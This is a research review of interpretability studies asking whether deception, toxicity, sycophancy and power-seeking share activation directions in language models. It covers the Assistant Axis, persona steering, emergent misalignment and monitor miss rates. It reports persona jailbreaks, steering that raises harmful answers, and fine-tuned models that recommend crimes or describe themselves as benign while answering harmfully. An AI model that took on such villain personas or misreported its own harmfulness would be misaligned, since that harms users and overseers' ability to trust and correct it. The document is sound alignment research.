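| Gemma 2 27B | Bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | Edgy, whimsical, mercurial, zealous, goofy |
| Qwen 3 32B | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | Mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent, manic |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | Flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter |

Of the three models, Llama has the axis closest to a moral one. Petty and bitter traits lie opposite diplomatic and supportive ones, and Lu and colleagues describe the axis as running from agreeable to antagonistic. In Gemma and Qwen, it runs from calm and methodical to volatile. This is not a moral contrast, since goofiness isn't a vice and villains can be calm and methodical.

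Steering experiments gave similar results. When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant end of the axis, Qwen often invented a human biography. Strong steering made Gemma and Llama theatrical and mystical. For example, when Gemma was playing a judge and was asked who it was, it replied, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft".

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) examines which words the axis makes Qwen more or less likely to use. The assistant end favored nouns related to assistance, while the opposite end favored mostly Chinese literary terms. Much of the axis may therefore reflect the difference between office prose and literature.

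Steering along the axis still affects safety, mainly when it is toward the assistant. Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, such as a cyberbully, and then ask a related question. Without steering, these worked 65–89% of the time. Steering toward the assistant made harmful answers much rarer, while steering away made them only slightly more common. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, but Yoo and colleagues found a similar asymmetry from a lower starting rate. They tested one jailbreak in nine languages. Steering toward the assistant reduced harmful assistance from 51% to 23%, and steering away at two thirds of that strength raised it to 58%.

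A character's distance from the assistant predicts harmful answers less well than the character's identity does. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a character for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. Qwen's position on the Assistant Axis during the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39–0.52, which accounts for 15–27% of the variation. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona opens up the possibility of harmful traits.

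Models also drift toward the far end when nobody asks for a character, especially in conversations with distressed users and in philosophical discussions about AI. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for the model's position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Activation capping raises any activation that falls below a minimum along the axis. If the axis is a unit vector $v$ and the minimum is 2, an activation at −1 along the axis gets $3v$ added, which brings it up to 2, while an activation at 4 stays as it is. Capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. It would probably do little about an assistant that lies in its usual polite manner, because that assistant's activations might never fall below the minimum.

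### Where deception, sycophancy and cruelty might lie

The traits deceptive, sycophantic and cruel don't appear in the study's tables of extreme traits, and similar traits and characters are spread across different components. The trickster is at the far end of the first component in Gemma and Qwen. In Qwen, the spy, saboteur and smuggler are opposite the caregiver and healer on the third component. In Qwen's separate map of traits, callous is opposite benevolent and forgiving on the third component. Qwen therefore seems to separate, at least partly, the contrast between kindness and coldness from the contrast between the assistant and other characters.

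Sycophancy might even lie on the assistant's side. The most similar traits in the tables are probably diplomatic and supportive, which are at the assistant end in Llama, opposite petty and bitter. If sycophancy lies near them, that would be evidence against the merging hypothesis, at least for Llama, because the hypothesis predicts that sycophancy lies with the other bad traits.

These are only hints, because a trait can have large projections on several components. A trait with a cosine of 0.6 with the third component could still have a cosine of up to 0.8 with the first. Lu and colleagues have released the axes and persona vectors for all three models, so a more direct check should take little work.

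### The axis in base models

Only Gemma 2 27B had a public base version for a direct comparison. Lu and colleagues ran the base model on answers that the post-trained Gemma had generated in character, then repeated the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the post-trained model, or angles of 22, 30 and 34 degrees. The default assistant again lay at one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues conclude that these axes probably formed during pretraining.

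They also report that each character's vector had a cosine above 0.99 between the two models. This sounds stronger than it is, because these vectors appear to be plain averages, which share a large component that has nothing to do with the character. Suppose the common part has length 10 and the part specific to a pirate has length 1. Even if post-training turned the pirate's part by 60 degrees, the cosine between the old and new vectors would be

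$$\frac{10^2 + \cos 60^\circ}{10^2 + 1} \approx 0.995.$$

The components are more informative, since the common part drops out when the average is subtracted.

The axes of the base and post-trained models may be similar partly because both models read the same text. A ghost and a consultant presumably use different words and sentences, so a network that represented only writing style might separate them along much the same axis. Nobody knows whether the base model would show this axis in text it wrote itself. But with the text held fixed, post-training rotated the main axes only modestly.

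A bigger problem is that the merging hypothesis concerns how much the traits share, which the direction of the shared axis doesn't measure. Post-training could enlarge the shared part, bringing the bad traits closer together, without changing the axis's direction. To test for this, Lu and colleagues would need to run the base model on the traits and compare how much variance the first component explains in each model. They report those shares only for the post-trained models.

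The base and post-trained models' lists of extreme characters on the first component differ more than the cosine of 0.93 suggests. Each list has ten characters, and only the bohemian, the bard and the engineer are on both. At least one label must also be wrong, because one table gives the same list for the post-trained Gemma that another gives for the base model.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues extracted the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the assistant end made the completions describe therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals more often, and religious or spiritual callings far less often. The self-descriptions also became more agreeable. This direction is therefore already linked to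 helpful people in base models, which is evidence that post-trained models inherit the helpful end of the axis. However, the axis itself came from post-trained models, and the experiment didn't measure how important it is in a base model.

Two Llama releases provide some evidence that post-training matters. In Llama 3.3 70B, the default assistant lies at one end of the first component. In Llama 3.1 70B it doesn't, and that component doesn't clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest. The two releases almost certainly share a base model. If so, the difference comes from their post-training or from noise in the extraction. Each model also wrote its own answers, so the later post-training may have changed how the model plays characters more than how it represents them.

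Comparing languages can't isolate the effect of post-training, because models presumably get less assistant training in Swahili than in English, but they also get less pretraining text. Yoo and colleagues extracted the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Noise explains little of this variation. Two independent runs in each language had a cosine of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so correcting for noise raises the Swahili figure only to 0.41. The axis was also longer in languages with more text on the web (rank correlation 0.90), which means the assistant and the characters were further apart.

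Chinese doesn't fit the trend. Its axis was the longest, but its cosine with the English axis was only 0.62. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may be defined partly by following rules, since Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese. If post-training caused this avoidance, it may also have changed the axis's direction, but testing this would require access to the training data.

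### Seven traits in four chat models

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* covers fewer traits, but they are closer to the ones this report is about. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite, and combined them with thirty questions. The table gives the average cosine between trait directions within the favorable group (honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility), within the unfavorable group (sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence), and between the two groups.

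| Model | Among favorable traits | Among unfavorable traits | Between the groups | Minimum share on one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.45 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.38 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.34 | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 31% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, is the smallest share of the total squared length that the first axis could account for. Seven perpendicular directions would give 14%. All four models therefore have a substantial shared axis, and in Gemma it accounts for at least half of the total.

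In Qwen, however, the unfavorable traits don't form a group, because their average cosine is almost zero. The study's averages imply that at least two of Qwen's 21 pairs have negative cosines, although it describes the cosines within each group as positive in every model. Qwen's power-seeking direction also changed the most when GPT-4.1 reworded the prompts (cosine 0.65 with the original), so the Qwen figures may depend heavily on the wording.

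Even in Gemma, the table provides little evidence about whether bad traits merge. Sycophancy and power-seeking are the only pair of bad traits, since confidence isn't one, and the table doesn't give their cosine separately. Deception and toxicity appear only as the opposites of honesty and harmlessness.

The prompts also build in some of the opposition between the groups. One of the prompts for the opposite of power-seeking tells the model that it is "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight". Suppose this prompt and the one for corrigibility put the model in the same state, $\mu_C$. With $\mu_P$ for power-seeking and $\mu_U$ for the opposite of corrigibility, the two directions are

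$$a = \mu_P - \mu_C, \qquad b = \mu_C - \mu_U.$$

If the three states are otherwise unrelated and equally spread out, the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is −0.5. A contrast between power-seeking and an unrelated trait wouldn't have this problem.

Since all four models had been through assistant training, their cosines can't show whether post-training created the split. One test could run the same prompts, rewritten as character descriptions, on the four base models. Sycophancy and power-seeking should be further apart in the base models if post-training merged them, and should have about the same cosine if their layout was inherited from pretraining.

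### Movement along a shared axis

The researchers also fine-tuned the four chat models on narrow datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Before and after training, they averaged each model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average had moved along each of the seven trait directions. Among the 48 runs used to calibrate their method, a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in this drift. Along this axis, harmlessness and helpfulness decreased most, with smaller decreases in honesty and corrigibility and smaller increases in power-seeking, confidence and sycophancy.

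Part of the 78.6% comes from overlap between the trait directions, although the drift looks like a shift from good assistant toward villain. When the researchers replaced each model's drift with movement of the same size in a random direction, one axis still accounted for 54.5% at the 95th percentile of a thousand simulations. Correcting for the overlap lowered the figure to 56.9% for all models together, but it remained at 67–98% within each model.

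Harmless fine-tuning on school math moved Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, though less far. In a closer comparison, the researchers trained each model on either reckless or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Llama drifted 72% as far with the sensible answers as with the reckless ones. Yet across the four models, at most 0.5% of answers were misaligned after the sensible training, compared with 7–26% after the reckless training. Some of the axis therefore seems to reflect fine-tuning in general, perhaps because any narrow training moves a model away from its usual assistant manner.

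A monitor using only the distance along this axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints in new datasets, while one using all seven traits missed 1.8%. A monitor based on honesty alone missed only 2.8%, so the improvement doesn't come mostly from having more dimensions. This suggests that the seven traits aren't just different measurements of one good-to-bad axis, because then honesty shouldn't do much better than the axis itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the one-axis monitor ignored the direction of movement and the study doesn't give the false alarm rate for honesty alone.

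The drift results also can't show whether the traits merged during fine-tuning. The researchers extracted the seven directions once, before fine-tuning, and used them as fixed coordinates. How far a model moves along those coordinates doesn't determine whether the angles between its trait directions change. Extracting the directions again from the fine-tuned models would show whether the angles changed.

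## Whether training on one bad trait brings out the others

Fine-tuning offers another way to test whether bad traits share a direction. If deception and toxicity do, and the model's behavior depends on that direction, then training a model to deceive should also make it more toxic. Suppose fine-tuning moves the average activation a distance $\delta$ along the direction $a$ of the trained trait. Its position along the direction $b$ of another trait then changes by

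$$\delta\,(a\cdot b) = \delta\cos(a,b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ have length 1. If post-training had raised the cosine from 0.2 to 0.6, the same fine-tuning would have three times the side effect in the post-trained model as in the base model. The merging hypothesis therefore predicts more spillover between bad traits after post-training, and inheritance predicts no difference. Both predictions assume that fine-tuning moves a model only along the trained trait, which turns out to be far from true.

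### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics, which they named emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Its frequency also depends on the questions, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

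Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme among its ideas for making money quickly.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From its 2.1 million features, they took a thousand that had become more active after the bad training, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting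 it made the misaligned versions behave better.

The shared-villain account comes largely from this result. It holds that training a model on bad advice about cars makes it more likely to adopt a villainous character, along with that character's other traits. But the misalignment score combined malice with the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so it doesn't show whether deception, toxicity and sycophancy all rose. The effect of one feature also doesn't rule out a role for the other nine.

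Wang and colleagues also report emergent misalignment in "models without safety training". These were "helpful-only" versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini, not base models. The helpful-only GPT-4o was post-trained on data without refusals, then trained against a reward model to answer every request. Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned it about as much as it did the ordinary GPT-4o. When reinforcement learning rewarded bad advice instead, the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version.

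So refusal training isn't what makes training on one narrow bad trait bring out the others. This counts against one version of the merging hypothesis, in which refusal training ties the bad traits together. Assistant training in general could still tie them together, because the helpful-only models had plenty of it.

Emergent misalignment is also less universal than the villain account suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the trained task. But smaller models can also become misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced misalignment rates of 17–35% in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.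 The training data and the criterion for misalignment evidently matter a lot.

### One persona subspace in four domains

Nadaf asked whether the structure behind emergent misalignment exists before the bad training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first generated answers under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, after a prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. Since the text of the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from how the prompt described the speaker.

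Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace from these differences for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It averaged 0.513 across domains, 657 times the 0.00078 (4/5,120) expected for random subspaces in a 5,120-dimensional space.

That number is less impressive than it looks because random subspaces are too easy a baseline. Subspaces for writing style, extracted the same way, overlapped at 0.801, about 1,025 times the random level. Nadaf's stronger result is that the persona subspace is mostly distinct from the style subspace, with an overlap of 0.182.

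The larger problem for the merging hypothesis is that all four domains used the same contrast, reckless against cautious. The study shows that one trait has a similar direction across four topics, but it doesn't compare recklessness with deception or flattery. Its results would have been much the same if the directions for those traits were perpendicular to the one for recklessness.

Nadaf's interventions are more informative about cause and effect:

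| Intervention | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added at the highest dose within the set limit | 45.4% |

Removing the subspace from the activations seems to prevent emergent misalignment completely, but it also prevented the model from learning to give bad advice. The model's score for learning this narrow behavior fell from 0.902 to zero. A behavior the model never learned can't spread to other behaviors, so the result is little evidence about how the spreading works. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the ability to represent a bad character at all.

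Adding the subspace avoids this problem because it involves no training. Steering the model toward recklessness produces misaligned answers to general questions, while random vectors of the same length don't. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by only 36%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or the intervention may be too weak at that point.

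Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking out the part of the subspace that lies along the Assistant Axis, and misalignment still fell to zero. This control matters because the subspace has a cosine of 0.565 with the Assistant Axis, so removing all of it might only have kept the model in its usual assistant manner.

Everything here comes from one post-trained model. Nadaf's fine-tunes on code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers after insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the educational version, so they didn't reproduce the higher rate after insecure code that defines the phenomenon. He leaves open whether pretraining or post-training created the subspace, and calls extracting it again from a base model the most valuable measurement still to make. "Pre-existing" in the title therefore means that the subspace existed before the bad fine-tuning, but not necessarily before post-training.

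### Do different bad lessons lead to the same place?

Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that independently trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. He found a similar overlap when he compared three published versions of Qwen trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts in their activations had a sharing index of 0.90, against 0.11 for comparable random weight changes. The models also resemble each other in what they write. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that misaligned answers from a model trained on bad medical advice became more likely, relative to aligned answers, in models trained on bad financial and sports advice. The increase was about as large as in the medical model itself.

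However, random weight changes are a poor stand-in for harmless fine-tuning, because the changes it makes aren't random either. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four domains and another on harmless data with the same number of tokens. The bad data raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 128 units and the harmless data raised it by 115, so about 90% of the increase didn't depend on the data being bad. The models' behavior differed much more, with 26.9% misaligned answers after the bad data and 1.0% after the harmless data. Part of the convergence could be common to all fine-tuned models, but that part evidently isn't enough to make them misaligned.

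The misaligned models also differ from one another more than a single shared villain persona would explain. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked 8 kinds of misaligned behavior across 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment showed very different mixes of these behaviors. Most of the earlier work relies on a single misalignment score, which hides these differences.

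Vetter and colleagues found a similar variety inside the models. They repeated the OpenAI analysis on four open post-trained models and steered with 126 candidate features, and 25 of them produced misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to turn the assistant evil, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. But in Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features gave three different kinds of bad answer to the same question. One led to megalomania ("One world, one people, all worshipping me"), one to strict rules about gender, and one to calls for mass mobilization. Vetter and colleagues don't compare the angles between these features, so they could still share a component.

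In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether a harmful model also describes itself as harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

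| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent personas and the others inverted personas. They found a similar split in Llama 3.1 70B, and they conclude that different bad datasets don't produce one consistent malicious character.

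The inverted models are weaker evidence against a villain persona than they appear, because a deceitful villain would also claim to be well behaved. An auditor can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it is lying about being harmful or its self-description never changed. Activations could help. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model, which fits an unchanged self-description better than lying. But the two directions came from quite different tasks, answering questions and rating oneself, which would make them less similar under either explanation.

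### Persona-model collapse

Under the villain account, bad training changes which character the assistant plays but leaves the model's range of characters intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the range itself deteriorates, so that the model distinguishes its characters less well.

Four models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and each character answered 30 moral questions ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after insecure code. Characters also answered repeated questions less consistently. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of that loss comes from fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code is secure.

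When Costa and Vicente had the original models play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness as unimportant, whereas the misaligned models, answering as themselves, rated both as highly important. This is direct evidence against the idea that the misaligned models had simply switched to a villain persona.

To look for the collapse in the activations, Costa and Vicente had versions of Qwen3-235B read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many dimensions the characters effectively occupied with the participation ratio,

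$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. Two axes with equal variance give 2, while a 9-to-1 split gives about 1.2. In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure code than before fine-tuning, and secure code accounted for about a third of that drop. Averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure version was only half a percentage point below the secure one.

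This is weak evidence of merging. Characters squeezed into fewer dimensions should lie closer to a common axis, but the effect is tiny outside the last layers, and persona vectors usually come from the middle of the network. The characters were also mostly ordinary people, so we can't tell from the study whether liars moved closer to bullies. Both fine-tuned versions of this Qwen model were also much less coherent. A judge scored the coherence of their open-ended answers at 46 (secure) and 51 (insecure) out of 100, down from 99 before training. The "base" models in the study had already been post-trained before this fine-tuning, so the results concern damage to a finished assistant rather than the effect of creating one.

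### A common direction that isn't bad

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Hunter, Terry and colleagues made the best case for caution about shared directions by training good traits as well as bad ones. In one experiment, they fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait. They then measured how each copy's average activation at layer 31 had shifted from the base model's on 50 neutral prompts, and used this shift as the trait's fine-tuning direction.

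All 276 pairs of trait directions had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84. A shared "bad" axis can't explain this, because the traits included honesty and cooperation as well as resource acquisition. The directions mostly shared a drift that occurred in every training run, whichever trait was trained, and this drift made up about 52% of each direction's length.

Drift of that size can hide real opposition. Scale each fine-tuning direction to length 1 and split it into a shared part $m$ of length 0.52 and a remainder perpendicular to it. If $r$ is the cosine between the remainders of two traits, then

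$$\cos = 0.52^2 + (1-0.52^2)\,r \approx 0.27 + 0.73\,r.$$

Two unrelated traits would have a cosine of 0.27. Two traits whose remainders are moderately opposed, with $r = -0.3$, would still have a positive cosine of 0.05. The overall cosine is negative only when $r$ is below about −0.37.

Hunter and colleagues therefore removed the shared part and looked at pairs of traits that are opposites in behavior, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. What remained of these pairs was no more opposed than what remained of random pairs ($p = 0.68$). In this model, then, sharply different good and bad behaviors didn't correspond to opposite movements of the activations.

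The null result is limited because the experiment used an early version of the dataset and one training run per trait, and noise in the remainders would hide a moderate opposition. A fine-tuning direction also differs from a trait direction. Subtracting the original model from the fine-tuned one doesn't cancel what the training texts have in common, such as format, length and polish, which the subtraction behind persona vectors does cancel. A base model that learns to write tidy chat answers will change a lot, whatever trait those answers express.

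*Persona Cartography* (2026) shows how much the training recipe matters. The researchers trained small sets of weight changes, called adapters, to raise or lower each of the Big Five personality traits. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the preference training, the same teacher model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair, so the teacher's style largely canceled out.

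With this recipe, every adapter that raised a trait had a negative cosine with the one that lowered it. The two also lay on opposite sides of the original model along the main axes of variation. *Persona Cartography* reports that this didn't happen unless both members of each pair came from the teacher. These cosines don't contradict the result from Qwen3-8B-Base, because they compare weight changes rather than activations, and two ends of one trait rather than two different traits. But they make it likely that whether opposites look opposite depends on a study's training data as well as the model.

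Even with this recipe, a control adapter meant to leave all five traits unchanged had almost as much effect as the agreeableness adapter on how often the model apologized for mistakes it hadn't made. Without the control, a researcher would probably have attributed most of this change in sycophancy to agreeableness.

### What pretraining supplies

To look for the kinds of pretraining text that villain personas might have come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features behind misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and abuse, and, for some features, sarcastic writing on almost any subject. The documents came from a public collection because only the developers know what these models were pretrained on, so the results only indicate the kind of text involved.

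Training on the human-written documents, cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new training prompts and answers inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% and incoherence stayed below 10%. Training the same model with the same settings on answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers, so the documents' villainous content contributed to the misalignment.

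Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing villain character to the assistant role rather than teaching the model a new one. That would explain why a story about a villain has little effect, while a similarly villainous answer from an assistant has more. It would also mean that bad traits can appear together in an assistant even if post-training hasn't changed the angles between their directions, because the villain already combined them. However, they ran these tests only on post-trained models, and the difference between human and synthetic texts may come from the format or from some other property of machine-written text.

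Changing the pretraining data doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models pretrained on different data, including one with additional alignment material. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad datasets, and none did consistently better than the others. The models had been through post-training before this fine-tuning. They may have learned a villain character from the ordinary fiction and history in all four pretraining datasets, or post-training may have introduced what the bad fine-tuning exploits.

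Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide a little evidence for the first possibility. They recorded activations on the evaluation questions before any bad training, in both the pretrained model and its instruct version. From either set of activations, they could predict how well aligned the answers would be after the bad training. The pretrained model's activations therefore already contain some information about which questions are vulnerable, though that information may be no more than the question's topic.

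### The same training in a base and a post-trained model

Hunter and colleagues come closest, in their main experiments, to the comparison needed to test the three hypotheses. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised each of 24 traits in several ways, including example answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. The judge then scored all the other traits. They measured spillover as the change in a trait they hadn't targeted, in standard deviations of that trait's scores on individual prompts.

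Spillover was not noticeably larger in post-trained models than in base models, which suggests that post-training did not merge traits in general. The typical side effect was about a quarter of the effect on the target trait, and this ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 in every breakdown, including the comparison of base and post-trained models. However, this average covers all 24 traits, so it could miss a merger among the bad ones.

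The pattern of side effects was also similar. Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which groups traits that rise and fall together, on 19 of the traits in each model. The same three groups appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is identical:

| Group | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall when they rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking, sycophancy | None prominent |
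| 2 | Agreeableness, caring about the user | Punitiveness, spitefulness |
| 3 | Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | None prominent |

The bad traits thus fall into at least two groups, one with sycophancy and power-seeking and another with spite. This is evidence against a single direction underlying all the bad traits. The pattern is similar in the base and post-trained Qwen models, which suggests that the post-trained model inherited it from the base model. The correlations between traits also modestly resemble those among human personality traits, about equally in the base model (0.32) and the post-trained one (0.35).

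Some of the agreement among the three models comes from training them on the same example answers. The factor analysis also uses a rotation that keeps the groups uncorrelated, so it tends to split up any component shared by all the bad traits. The scores measure behavior, and two models can behave the same way even if the angles between their trait directions differ.

The side effects depended on the training method more than one would expect if the angles between traits determined them. Side effects from supervised fine-tuning correlated at only 0.42 with those from reinforcement learning, although both methods targeted the same traits. The side effects were also often asymmetric. Training for spite raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spite by only 0.12. As with steering, cosines alone can't explain this asymmetry. Training for some harmless traits also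 had harmful side effects. For example, training for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62.

Drift appeared here too. Whichever trait Hunter and colleagues trained, the post-trained Qwen3.5-9B tended to show less concern for the user (−0.99 on average) and comply with more harmful requests (+0.56). Across the 24 traits, this average change had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the post-trained model and its base, so fine-tuning seems to have undone some of the post-training.

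This gives bad traits a way to rise together without sharing anything. Suppose fine-tuning moves the model by $\delta a + m$, where $m$ is the drift. The position along another trait's direction $b$ then changes by

$$\delta\,(a\cdot b) + m\cdot b.$$

Suppose the directions for deception, toxicity and spite are perpendicular, and post-training lowered the model's position on each by 1. If training on spite undoes a fifth of that post-training shift, deception and toxicity both rise by 0.2, even though $a \cdot b$ is zero for each pair of directions. A base model has no assistant training to undo, so it would not show this part of the effect. The side effect could therefore be larger in the post-trained model, just as it would be if post-training had merged the directions.

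Undoing post-training can't be the whole story of emergent misalignment, since harmless data produced only 1.0% misaligned answers in Nadaf's experiment. But it does mean that a matched test needs harmless training as a control in both models. One would fine-tune a base model and its post-trained version on bad medical advice, and two more copies on good medical advice, all in the same plain-text format. The good-advice copy is also a better baseline than the untouched base model, which barely acts as an assistant at all. A judge would score deception, toxicity and sycophancy separately, and the comparison would be between the two gaps:

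$$\left(\text{bad} - \text{good}\right)_{\text{post-trained}} - \left(\text{bad} - \text{good}\right)_{\text{base}}.$$

Under merging, the difference should be positive for all three traits. Under inheritance, it should be near zero, and under selective change, it could be positive for toxicity and negative for sycophancy. Extracting the trait directions from all four copies would show whether a difference in behavior came with a difference in the angles between those directions.
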